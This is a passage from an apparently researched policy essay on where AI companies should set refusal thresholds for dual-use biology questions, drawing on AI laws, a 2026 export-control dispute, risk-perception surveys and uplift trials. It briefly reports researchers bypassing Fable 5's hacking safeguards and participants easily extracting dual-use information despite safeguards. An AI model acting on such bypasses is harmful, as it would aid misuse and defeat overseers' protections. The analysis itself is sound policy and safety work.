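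Negligence law also exposes companies to more liability for harmful answers than for harmful refusals. Victims of an attack might sue over an answer that helped the attacker, but a patient whose treatment came late because a model refused a researcher's question would have almost no chance of winning. A company that cared only about lawsuits would therefore refuse too much. But no company could pay full compensation for an epidemic that killed millions, so the threat of a lawsuit is too weak a deterrent for the worst harms.

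### What AI laws require

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws aimed at the developers of the most capable models. All of these laws let the developer set the refusal threshold.

| Law | Applies from | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
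| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, with annual independent audits from 2028 |
| EU AI Act, rules for the most capable general-purpose models | August 2025 | Assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents |

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk resembles the companies' own thresholds. It covers a model that gives expert-level help with a biological or chemical weapon and so contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. It excludes information the public can find in much the same form outside AI models. This exclusion is a rough test of uplift and, like OpenAI's 2021 baseline, does not treat information as already available just because other companies' chatbots supply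 it.

California's SB 53 lets large developers decide how to measure the risk and what to do about it, but the state can seek up to $1 million for each violation if a developer does not follow its own framework. A company that promised to block a stated share of dangerous requests could face a penalty if it missed the target. A promise of "appropriate safeguards" is much harder to break, so the law may discourage companies from publishing precise thresholds.

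The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have banned the release of models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated amendments that removed the ban. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the law now applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) identifies Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of such developers. An auditor could check whether a company's classifier works as described, but the law does not specify which biology questions the classifier should block.

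The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter must assess the risk that their models will help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They must define levels of risk and decide in advance which they will accept. European officials can question those choices and, since August 2026, fine companies that break the Act. The public has more influence under this system than under the American laws, but the company still proposes the threshold.

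The US government has no comparable system. The Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* describes the safeguards on the most capable models as mostly voluntary. The gaps it identifies include the lack of a comprehensive federal law that would let officials stop a deployment.

### The June 2026 order

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to override Anthropic's decision about who could use its models. It sent the company a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards. Officials acted after learning that researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards on hacking. The order did not concern biology, but it is a clear case of a government overriding a company's judgment of how much risk to accept.

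Anthropic said at launch that no safeguard would be perfect and that it aimed to make bypasses narrow or expensive. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it called the reported weakness minor and said that other public models had the same abilities. The government considered the problem serious. Rozenshtein (2026) recounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused.

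The order's legal basis was doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds, a law allowing temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security and a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The order, however, covered foreigners from every country. The department also treated using a model over the internet as an export, although its published opinions from 2009 to 2014 had concluded that remote use of cloud software was not an export. In January 2026 the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought existing law did not cover it.

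Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* concludes that the order's legal backing "appears novel and uncertain". No court settled the question. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) reports that a customer with employees in Canada sued the government on June 23 but dropped the case after access returned.

The government lifted the controls on June 30, after helping Anthropic train a new classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless requests during routine programming. The dispute therefore moved the threshold towards caution, and legitimate users also lost access to the model for more than two weeks.

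The order had few of the qualities that make law attractive as a standard. The letter became public only when Bloomberg obtained it, and Anthropic says it gave no details of the security concern. Rozenshtein called it "standardless". Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) warned that such private orders leave companies and the public uninformed about the threat. A defender of the order could reply that officials may need to act within hours and that, unlike Anthropic's executives, they answer to an elected president. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models. It wants a transparent process, set out in a statute and based on technical facts, and anyone who favors following the law should want the same.

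### Lists that lag behind the science

Critics of the legal view argue that the law changes too slowly. The government must review the select-agent list at least every two years, but a newly engineered pathogen may not be on it. Evidence about AI also lags. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 meeting where one participant pointed out that research then shaping policy had come out in 2024 and tested models from 2022.

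US policy on dangerous gain-of-function research, which makes a pathogen more transmissible or more harmful, shows how long a gap in the rules can last. On May 5, 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to suspend federal funding for such work until the White House science office replaced the government's 2024 oversight policy. The office's 120-day deadline passed in September 2025 without a replacement. The order also called for a strategy on research without federal funding, which the existing rules barely covered. The order did not make explaining the science a crime, so it gave companies no threshold for refusing requests.

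One reply is that the most important prohibitions do not depend on lists. The Biological Weapons Convention prohibits agents by purpose, so it covers even those that nobody has made yet. A court can judge purpose by examining a defendant's emails and equipment, but a chatbot has only the conversation, which usually doesn't provide enough evidence. Lists are easier for a classifier to apply, but they go out of date.

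### Different countries, different laws

Kolt and colleagues point out that a company has to decide whose law its system should follow. It could be the law where the company, its servers, the user, or the people at risk are located. The choice matters because American law is unusually protective of speech. In Britain, section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000 makes it a crime to collect or possess, without a reasonable excuse, information likely to be useful to a terrorist, even if the person has no plan to use it. A user in London could therefore be prosecuted for having an answer that would be lawful in Texas.

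Companies can adjust their answers to the user's location, as Kolt and colleagues suggest, but users can disguise where they are. Following the strictest country's law everywhere would avoid that problem, but it would let one legislature decide what people in every other country may learn. Users can also switch to models from other countries. According to Lawfare, the Chinese company Z.ai released a downloadable model the day after the June order and promoted it as available across borders, while a Japanese developer advertised its own model as free of export-control risk. These are marketing claims, but they show how a national rule can lead users to models it does not cover.

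### Lawful and safe

The most fundamental objection is that legislatures never meant legality to show that an answer is safe. Criminal law identifies people who deserve punishment, and it requires proof of intent or knowledge partly to protect the innocent. It leaves many dangers to other safeguards, such as controls on materials and the difficulty of laboratory work. When the Justice Department argued in 1997 that restricting one source would achieve little, it was considering books and websites, which cannot answer follow-up questions or correct a reader's mistakes. Its argument is much weaker if a model supplies help that no other source provides.

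Supporters of the legal view can reply that if the law is out of date, legislators should change it, because otherwise companies would be making rules that voters never approved. This is a good argument for new legislation, but a company still needs a threshold while it waits. Congress took four years to pass section 842(p), and the First Amendment might prevent it from banning some dangerous answers. Also, leaving an answer lawful doesn't require anyone to give it. A chemistry teacher may decline to explain a poison to a stranger without overriding a democratic decision, though a refusal by a company that millions of people rely on has much larger effects.

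A company that follows the law must also choose between its letter and its purpose. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) warns that an AI system trained to satisfy the exact wording could find ways around the law's purpose. It also argues that asking the system to follow that purpose leads back to the problem of choosing values. A company that read section 842(p) literally would answer any weapons question from a user whose plans it did not know. If it instead asked which answers would defeat the statute's purpose, it would need experts to estimate uplift and someone to decide how much risk was acceptable.

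## Whether the public is more alarmed than the experts

Breyer and Sunstein both wrote that the public worries too much about small risks. If that holds for AI, giving the public more say over refusal thresholds would make chatbots refuse more requests. Recent surveys only partly support that assumption. The public likes AI less than AI researchers do and sees less benefit in it, but rates a major disaster as less likely than forecasters do.

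### AI researchers

The comparison that best fits the usual picture of a more alarmed public comes from Germany. In *Misalignments in AI Perception*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts, mostly from Germany and the Netherlands, on 71 things AI might do within ten years. Each person saw 15 of these, such as "creates many jobs" or "can no longer be controlled by humans", and rated how likely each was, how risky it would be for them personally, how useful it would be, and how good or bad it would be overall. The researchers converted the answers to a scale from −100 to +100.

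On average, the public rated the risk at 35 and the experts at 19. The public rated usefulness at −5 and the experts at 15. The experts also thought the developments were more likely to happen than the public did.

Brauner and colleagues also estimated how strongly each group's overall opinion of AI depended on the risks and benefits it saw. Among the public, the overall rating was 0.36 points lower for each extra point of perceived risk and 0.70 points higher for each extra point of perceived usefulness. For experts, the figures were 0.20 and 0.62. If the risk rose by 10 points, the public would need about 5 points of extra usefulness to keep the same overall opinion, and the experts about 3. On these figures, the public gives risk about 1.6 times as much weight, relative to benefit, as the experts do, which is far less than the tenfold weighting in the earlier invented example. This ratio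 is a loose measure of what people would trade, because it compares the general attitudes of different people and nobody in the study had to give up a benefit to avoid a risk.

The gap between the public and the experts varied widely by topic, which the averages don't show. The public saw much more risk than the experts in self-driving cars (36 against −11) and in AI that decides on medical treatments (46 against 13). But the experts gave a higher risk rating to the statement that criminals would misuse AI, 78 against the public's 68. They also thought it more likely (91 against 68) and worse overall (−92 against −66). Only about 25 experts rated each statement, so the 10-point difference in risk could be due to chance. Still, the study gives no reason to think that AI experts are less worried than the public about deliberate misuse, which refusals are meant to prevent.

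A much larger survey found a similar pattern. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of 4,260 AI researchers from around the world and compares some of their answers with 2023 surveys of the British public. The researchers answered in mid-2024, before companies tightened their biology safeguards.

| Opinion | AI researchers | UK public |
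|---|---|---|
| Benefits of AI outweigh or balance the risks | 87% | 57% |
| Risks outweigh the benefits | 9% | 28% |
| AI will not have a positive impact on people's lives | under 1% | 36% |

Researchers and the public agreed much more about harms. Both chose disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime as the three main ways AI could make people's lives worse. When O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers to name their greatest worry, malicious use was the most common answer, at 11%, while about 3% named a threat to human existence.

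The gap between AI researchers and the public is therefore mostly about benefits. O'Donovan and colleagues also describe a 2025 survey by Luye Bao and others in which 41% of AI scientists, but only 21% of the public, saw both high risks and high benefits in AI. Someone enthusiastic about AI may still want strict safeguards on part of it. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, experts were more optimistic than the public, but both groups wanted more regulation.

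### Forecasters and security specialists

The public can seem less alarmed than experts when researchers ask for probabilities instead of attitudes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey, run from May 19 to June 10, 2026, that asked for the chance that by the end of 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did at least $100 billion of damage. The median answer was 35% among the public, 62% among AI experts and 70% among superforecasters.

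One likely reason is that experts expect AI to improve faster than the public does. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025), which presented the panel's first results, lists this among its main findings. People who expect more capable systems should also expect more ways for those systems to cause harm. The experts' forecasts depend heavily on the pace of progress. The median expert put the chance of AI killing more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2050 at 1% if progress up to 2030 is slow and 5% if it is rapid.

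But the 62% figure is weak evidence about biological weapons. Fifty deaths is a low threshold for a period of more than 24 years, and the forecasters thought the most likely causes were AI errors in critical infrastructure and cyberattacks, followed by military systems. They considered transport accidents and deliberate human weaponisation of AI less likely. The public might give a lower probability than the experts for the whole category but a higher one for an epidemic that someone started with a chatbot's help.

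Most of the panel's experts don't specialise in epidemics either. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), the experts in an earlier round were 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks. Some of the think-tank researchers may work on biosecurity, but the institute does not list biosecurity as a category.

Other experts' answers are hard to reconcile with the panel's. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 AI experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which participants see each other's anonymous answers and can revise their own. Those who rated the risk from AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks gave an average 21% chance that it would cause a catastrophe by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion of damage.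 The average was 12% if governments and companies took pragmatic precautions. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts were asked about a harmful event from any AI cause, with a far lower threshold for deaths, yet they gave at most a one-in-four chance of it happening by 2031.

Saeri and colleagues describe their figures as summaries of expert belief, not frequencies calibrated against real events. Their category also combines hacking, autonomous weapons and biological weapons, so a biosecurity team could not use the 21% directly. The category was the most common choice when all the experts picked their three greatest concerns, but only 27% of them picked it.

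The survey most relevant to biological and chemical refusals included no public sample. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* surveyed 111 national security practitioners between April and July 2026. Of those who answered on the subject, 64% were very or extremely concerned that AI would worsen the dual-use problem in biology, compared with 41% for chemistry. A third said that AI already meaningfully raised the risk that someone would develop a biological weapon, another 37% expected it to within two or three years, and 12% thought it unlikely ever to. The institute worked with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of AI, and people already worried about AI may have been more willing to take part.

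The practitioners also estimated the risk of an AI catastrophe that killed at least 10 million people and gave the level of risk they considered acceptable. Of those who answered both questions, 61% put the risk at or above their acceptable level. Surveys rarely separate the two. Asking the public similar questions would show whether people disagree with specialists about the size of the risk or about how much of it to accept.

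The people who run AI companies say they are worried too. Axios reporters write in *Behind the Curtain* that they asked AI leaders in private which risk worried them most, and almost all named a deadly pathogen. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with senior figures from Microsoft and Meta, signed an open letter that warned about biological weapons developed with AI and called for more safeguards. A company that refused fewer biology questions would therefore struggle to argue that only uninformed people are worried.

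### What pollsters have asked

American polls from 2026 show widespread unease about AI, but much of it has little to do with weapons. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that 64% of adults held that view in an October poll. About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted the government to protect workers. According to Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026), Americans feared what AI might do to politics or the economy more than they feared cyberterrorism. A company would be wrong to read these results as demands for stricter biology classifiers, because a chatbot's refusal to explain a virus doesn't help someone who fears losing a job to AI.

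The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (September 2026) found that 52% of Americans were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about AI agents doing so on their own. It also found that 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and that 74% had little or no trust in the companies' leaders. That distrust gives the public a reason to want someone other than the company to set the refusal threshold, whether it ends up stricter or looser.

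For *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute polled 1,007 likely voters in June and had them choose between pairs of policies. One policy would require companies to take safety measures against extreme risks from their most advanced models, including the creation of biological weapons and escape from human control. It won all six of the pairings in which it appeared. Because the question combined weapons with loss of control, the result does not show how much either one mattered. The participants also came from opt-in online panels, which makes the stated margin of error of 4.2 points less reliable than in a random sample. Another question described government tests, before release, of whether models could help with cyberattacks, biological weapons or nuclear attacks. Such tests could inform a refusal threshold, but a voter can support them without having a view on where the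 threshold should be.

The closest polling on the trade-off is in the AI Policy Institute's undated *Voters Favor Caution with Dual-Use AI*, which seems to be older. Voters read about both the benefits and the risks of dual-use AI in fields ranging from medical research to filmmaking, and most thought the benefits did not make up for the risks. They were judging whole fields, though, and a refusal threshold applies to particular requests within a field. A person could be wary of AI in medical research and still want a chatbot to explain a laboratory result.

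No published poll from 2025 or 2026 appears to measure how many legitimate biology or chemistry questions people think a chatbot should refuse in order to stop a dangerous one. Support for safety standards is a poor substitute, because most people would not notice the drawbacks. The 86% in the Quinnipiac poll accepted slower AI development, which many Americans want anyway. A better question would specify a loss people care about, such as a month's delay to a vaccine, and how much accepting it would reduce the chance of an attack. The pollster would need to vary both numbers to see whether the answers changed, since Sunstein's arsenic experiment suggests they might hardly change.

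In one large survey that asked about biosecurity, the public seemed hopeful rather than alarmed. The organisation Seismic surveyed 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland about AI's likely effects over the next five years. Of all the areas listed, respondents expected the greatest benefit in "biosecurity and pandemic prevention", and those with high incomes were even more optimistic about it.

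The survey's wording makes this result hard to interpret. A specialist may read "biosecurity" as protection against engineered pathogens, but someone who remembers Covid-19 may think of faster vaccines and better warning of outbreaks. A person could also expect AI to help a few attackers and still give a positive answer, because they expected it to help more with natural outbreaks. Participants rated biosecurity as less of a problem today than anything else on the list except AI itself, which suggests that few had engineered epidemics in mind. The survey is decent evidence that people expect medical benefits from AI, some of which over-refusal puts at risk, but not that they think chatbots should answer more questions about pathogens.

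### What expert–lay comparisons can show

In *Differences in expert and lay judgements of risk*, Rowe and Wright (2001) examined nine studies that compared experts with the public. They found little evidence that experts judged risks differently from the public or more accurately. The belief that the two groups see risk differently owes much to psychometric studies from the 1970s and 1980s.

The main problem was that the groups differed in more than expertise. *Aviation Risk Perception* (Thomson, Önkal and colleagues, 2004) explains that age, sex, education and culture all affect how people judge risk, and none of the nine studies had matched its experts and lay people on them. Most also never checked whether either group was right. Some people may have counted as experts because of their jobs, without anyone knowing how accurate their judgments were.

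The recent AI surveys have the same weaknesses. In Brauner and colleagues' study, the experts were 78% male with a median age of about 37, while the public sample was 48% male with a median age of 51. More than half of the experts rated their own knowledge of AI as basic or well informed rather than expert. The researchers surveyed by O'Donovan and colleagues were 81% male, and 71% had doctorates. Some of the difference in attitudes may therefore be between young, highly educated men and everyone else. The forecasts for 2050 can't be checked yet, so the experts' higher figure does not show that the public is complacent.

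Expertise helps in the right conditions. Thomson and colleagues compared 36 experienced helicopter pilots with 28 trainees, all of them Turkish men with the same military education. The pilots' ratings of 13 kinds of incident followed the true frequencies more closely. For five of the 13, including lightning and bird strikes, the trainees saw significantly more risk than the pilots did, which fits the idea that novices are over-alarmed. But the pilots had learned from detailed reports on real accidents. In a test without such close matching, Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2002), in *An empirical test of the relative validity of expert and lay judgements*, found that both experts and lay people were quite good at putting lethal events in order of likelihood, with the experts only modestly better overall.

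Thomson and colleagues draw on a framework that predicts experts will judge well when a task resembles their daily work and they get accurate feedback. A virologist meets both conditions when judging whether an answer would solve a common laboratory problem, but nobody meets them when estimating how many people would attempt an attack with a chatbot's help. On this view, experts deserve more deference on some parts of u, the uplift term in the decision rule, than on a single probability of disaster.

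Experts' views also vary with their employer. Neil, Malmfors and Slovic's *Intuitive toxicology* (1992) reports that toxicologists differed greatly from lay people in their views of chemical risks, but that toxicologists in industry, universities and government also differed from one another. O'Donovan and colleagues found that AI researchers at companies were more likely than other AI researchers to say that the public worries too much. A company that consults only its own staff may therefore hear a more relaxed opinion than outside experts would give.

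### Which way the threshold would move

The decision rule's cutoff falls when people give more weight to harm or see less benefit in an answer, and it rises when they think harm is less likely. Some of the measured disagreements therefore lower the cutoff, while others raise it.

| Where the public differs | Change if a company adopted the public's view |
|---|---|
| Gives risk more weight relative to benefit (Brauner and colleagues) | Lower cutoff, more refusals |
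| Sees less benefit in AI (Brauner and colleagues, O'Donovan and colleagues) | Lower cutoff, more refusals |
| Thinks a major AI disaster is less likely (Forecasting Research Institute) | Higher cutoff, fewer refusals |

The first and third differences seem to be roughly the same size. Suppose the starting estimates in the earlier example, which gave a cutoff of 0.1%, represent the experts' view. If the company multiplied the harm term by 1.6 to match the public's weighting, the cutoff would fall to about 0.06%. If it multiplied the harm term by 35/62 instead, the cutoff would rise to about 0.18%. With both changes, the cutoff would be about 0.11%, close to the original. None of these surveys measured attitudes to a particular biology question, so we can conclude only that the two effects could cancel out. The public's lower opinion of AI's benefits would push the cutoff down again, but general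 scepticism about AI is weak evidence of what an answer is worth to a doctor or a student.

A company can adopt some of the public's views without adopting them all. Under Christiansen and Hallsson's proposal, it would combine the public's values with the best available facts. If the experts' forecasts are better than the public's, and the public's heavier weighting of risk reflects values and not a mistake, the company would use the experts' probability and the public's weighting. On these figures, that gives the cutoff of 0.06%, which is stricter than the cutoff from either group's views alone.

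Disagreement among specialists could move the threshold much further. In one group, national security practitioners, 12% doubt that AI will ever meaningfully raise the risk of biological weapons. In their view, u is close to zero, and a chatbot should answer nearly every biology question. But a third of practitioners think AI already raises the risk meaningfully, which would mean the company may need to refuse many of those questions.

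## How accurate expert estimates have been

Unlike the forecasts for 2050, some shorter-range forecasts about AI and biology can already be checked. Experts wrongly expected AI models to need several more years to match virologists on a written test. They also expected models to help beginners in the laboratory far more than the models did. A company that relied on both forecasts would have underestimated the risk before 2025 and overestimated it afterwards.

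### Forecasts of an epidemic

*Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, revealed the first mistake. The study surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. Most of the experts had doctorates, and 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. Participants estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how that chance would change in 13 scenarios about what AI could do.

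The median expert put the yearly risk of an epidemic that kills at least 100,000 people at 0.3%. That estimate rose to 1.5% if AI could match the best of several teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers how to fix experiments that have gone wrong. Some other capabilities raised it by a similar amount, and the superforecasters gave similar answers. The increase of 1.2 percentage points comes to at least 1,200 more expected deaths a year.

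In a related scenario where AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make a live influenza virus, the median expert put the risk at 1.25%. The median estimate fell to 0.4% if companies kept their best models closed and protected them against attempts to bypass their safeguards, and if the law required sellers of made-to-order DNA to screen customers and orders. By that estimate, these measures together would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk, but it doesn't show what refusals would achieve without the DNA screening.

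Oddly, the experts saw slightly more danger in a model doing well on a test (1.5%) than in millions of people being able to make a virus (1.25%), which is much closer to an attack. They may have reasoned that a model able to pass the test would also help skilled people. Or the estimates may be too rough for such a small difference to mean anything.

Most participants expected AI to match the top virologists only after 2030. When the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, ran the test on human teams, they found that OpenAI's o3 model had already reached that level by April 2025. AI had probably also reached a second listed capability. Scores have risen since. According to *Section 2*, a reader's notes on an Anthropic system card, Claude Mythos Preview scored 57% on a version of the test in 2026, compared with an expert baseline of 22%.

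Taken literally, the experts' forecasts meant that the risk had been 1.5% all along. But when the institute surveyed a different group some months after o3's result, the median estimate for 2028 was again 0.3%. The later survey defined an epidemic slightly more broadly, which should, if anything, have raised the estimate. The second group may have given too little weight to the test result, or the first may have overestimated how much passing the test would matter.

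### A trial with beginners

Anthropic has argued that researchers need to compare people using AI with people using the internet to learn how much AI adds to the risk, and that a quiz cannot settle the question. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such experiment in a physical laboratory. Active Site, a research non-profit, recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models of mid-2025, and the other 76 to use the internet alone.

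For eight weeks, both groups spent four hours a day in an equipped laboratory. They had safety training but no technical instruction, and had to work out which methods and materials to use. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests, so the trial measured what the models could contribute if they seldom refused. The main outcome was whether a participant completed three core tasks that together stand in for the work of making a virus. The tasks used a harmless virus.

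Four people with AI (5.2%) and five with only the internet (6.6%) completed all three tasks. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members sell AI models, helped pay for the trial and had a representative on its advisory board. But the researchers registered their main outcome in advance, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

There were so few successes that two more in the AI group would have put it ahead of the group without AI. When planning the trial, the researchers assumed that 40% would succeed with AI and 19% without. At the success rates they observed, they calculated that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

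Suppose someone thought beforehand that AI was equally likely to double the odds of success or to make no difference. A trial like this would find no significant effect about 64% of the time if AI doubled the odds and about 95% of the time if it made no difference. The null result should therefore lower that person's confidence in a doubling only from 50% to about 40%. If they had considered a tripling instead, their confidence in it should fall from 50% to about 22%. The AI group's slightly lower success rate should reduce confidence in either effect a bit further.

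The AI group did better on less demanding measures. It had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, and more of its members completed 21 of the 22 steps tracked. On the core task that most people managed, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, and the AI group finished about six days sooner. In an unplanned analysis, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI probably helped somewhat, but it is unlikely to have tripled beginners' chance of success on such tasks.

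### What forecasters expected

Thirty superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted the study's results before anyone outside the study knew them. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, gives the median forecasts. The last column divides the second figure by the first.

| Group | Success with internet only | Success with AI | Ratio |
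|---|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The biosecurity experts' forecasts fell between those of the other two groups. Superforecasters came closest to the actual success rates and virologists did worst, although the groups are small and the differences between them are not statistically significant. Whether these results favor asking generalists over specialists depends on the measure. The virologists badly overestimated what beginners could do with any kind of help, perhaps because the work is now easy for them. But their forecast that AI would multiply the success rate by 1.3 was the closest to the pooled estimate of 1.4, while the superforecasters expected AI to double it.

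The difference between the two success rates matters more for u in the decision rule than either rate does. The virologists predicted a gain of 10 percentage points, and the superforecasters predicted a gain of 8. The trial found a loss of 1.4 points, and even allowing for chance, a gain of more than about 7 would be surprising. Both predictions were therefore too high. Righetti's GovAI risk model assumed a 10-point gain for a future system, which was also too high, at least as a description of mid-2025.

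Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters learned the results and answered again. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk of a human-caused epidemic in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and from 0.18% to 0.10% among the 15 people who had predicted the trial best.

The individual estimates behind these medians varied widely. In the first survey, a quarter of the forecasters put the risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter at 1% or more, which is 200 times higher. The spread was much narrower in the second survey, but by then the forecasters had seen one another's answers, so some may have shifted their estimates towards those of the group.

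If people forecast the trial well, that is some reason to trust their forecasts about epidemics too, but the trial tested only laboratory skill, one of the six inputs in Righetti's model. Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that superforecasters in an earlier forecasting tournament also gave lower chances of most biological catastrophes than biorisk experts did. No outcome has yet shown which group was right.

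Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters what a repeat of the trial with newer models would find. The median forecast was that 7% of the AI group would succeed in 2026 and 11% in 2030. If a 2026 repeat found 25% success with AI and 5% without, the forecasters would put the risk of an epidemic at 0.7%. A fivefold increase in the success rate would roughly double the risk, because lack of skill is only one of the obstacles to an attack. There is some reason to doubt the forecast of slow progress, since participants in the 2025 study predicted progress on the virology test at least five years too late.

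### Bad advice or clumsy hands

Whether newer models would do better depends on why the beginners failed. One explanation is that laboratory work takes tacit knowledge, the manual skill and judgment that people acquire by practice. Some of the trial's evidence fits this. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

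Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, offer another explanation. With colleagues at SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, they read participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. They focused on a core task whose first step, choosing materials and a method, can be done entirely at a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen the right materials, but only 12 completed the task, which made hands-on work look like the main obstacle.

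According to the notebooks, many of the 56 had asked for the right materials along with wrong ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used both suitable materials and a suitable method in their final attempt. The success rate at the hands-on stage could therefore have been as high as 41% (12 of 29) instead of 21%. That is an upper estimate, because people who chose well may also have been better in the laboratory. But it suggests that wrong advice from the models was a large part of the problem, and developers can fix wrong advice much more easily than poor laboratory skills.

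Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes they found and cope better with badly worded questions. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) conclude that biosecurity professionals should not rely on inexperience to keep people safe. Both articles come from SecureBio, and neither reports a new trial in which beginners used 2026 models in a laboratory. The 5.2% figure is plausibly out of date, but nobody has measured by how much.

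### What the trial could not show

Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case. Participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with access never showed the models a picture of their work. A determined person might learn to get more out of the same models. But the trial was easier than real life in other ways, since participants had a laboratory, the materials they needed and separate tasks instead of one continuous project.

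A trial of this size is also very unlikely to detect rare successes. Suppose AI enabled one in 500 beginners to do the work when they otherwise could not. There would be an 86% chance that the AI group of 77 included no such person, and a single one would barely change the group's average. Among the 20 million science and engineering graduates in Righetti's model, the same effect would produce 40,000 newly capable people. Most of them would be harmless, but safeguards are meant to stop the few who would not be.

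The trial also included no trained biologists. Biologists could ask better questions and spot more of the models' errors, so they may gain more from the same answers. Anthropic's broad restrictions on Fable 5 are aimed at well-resourced groups with such skills, so a trial of undergraduates is weak evidence for or against those restrictions. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a co-author's reflections on the trial, which explain why trials with experts are harder to run. Expert teams are difficult to recruit, there is no agreed measure of success for new research, and the work needs closer oversight.

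### Studies of written work

Other studies published in 2026 found much larger effects, but on tasks people did at a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 beginners problems from eight sets of biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without a science background alternated between working with AI and with the internet alone. The other 47, who had technical training and could program, each worked under only one of these conditions.

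Beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, with a plausible range from 2.63 to 6.87. Beginners with AI also outscored experts on three of the four task sets that had expert scores, though the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question, which makes the result less impressive. *Novice Uplift?*, a commentary on the study, points out that accuracy rose only from about 5% to 17%, so beginners with AI still got most answers wrong.

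The models often scored higher alone than beginners did with their help, which suggests that the beginners were not using them as effectively as they could. Uplift could therefore grow as users become more skilled, even if the models stay the same. About 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the models' safeguards. But only 11% of them used Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had released with stricter protections, so the figure is weak evidence of how well current classifiers work.

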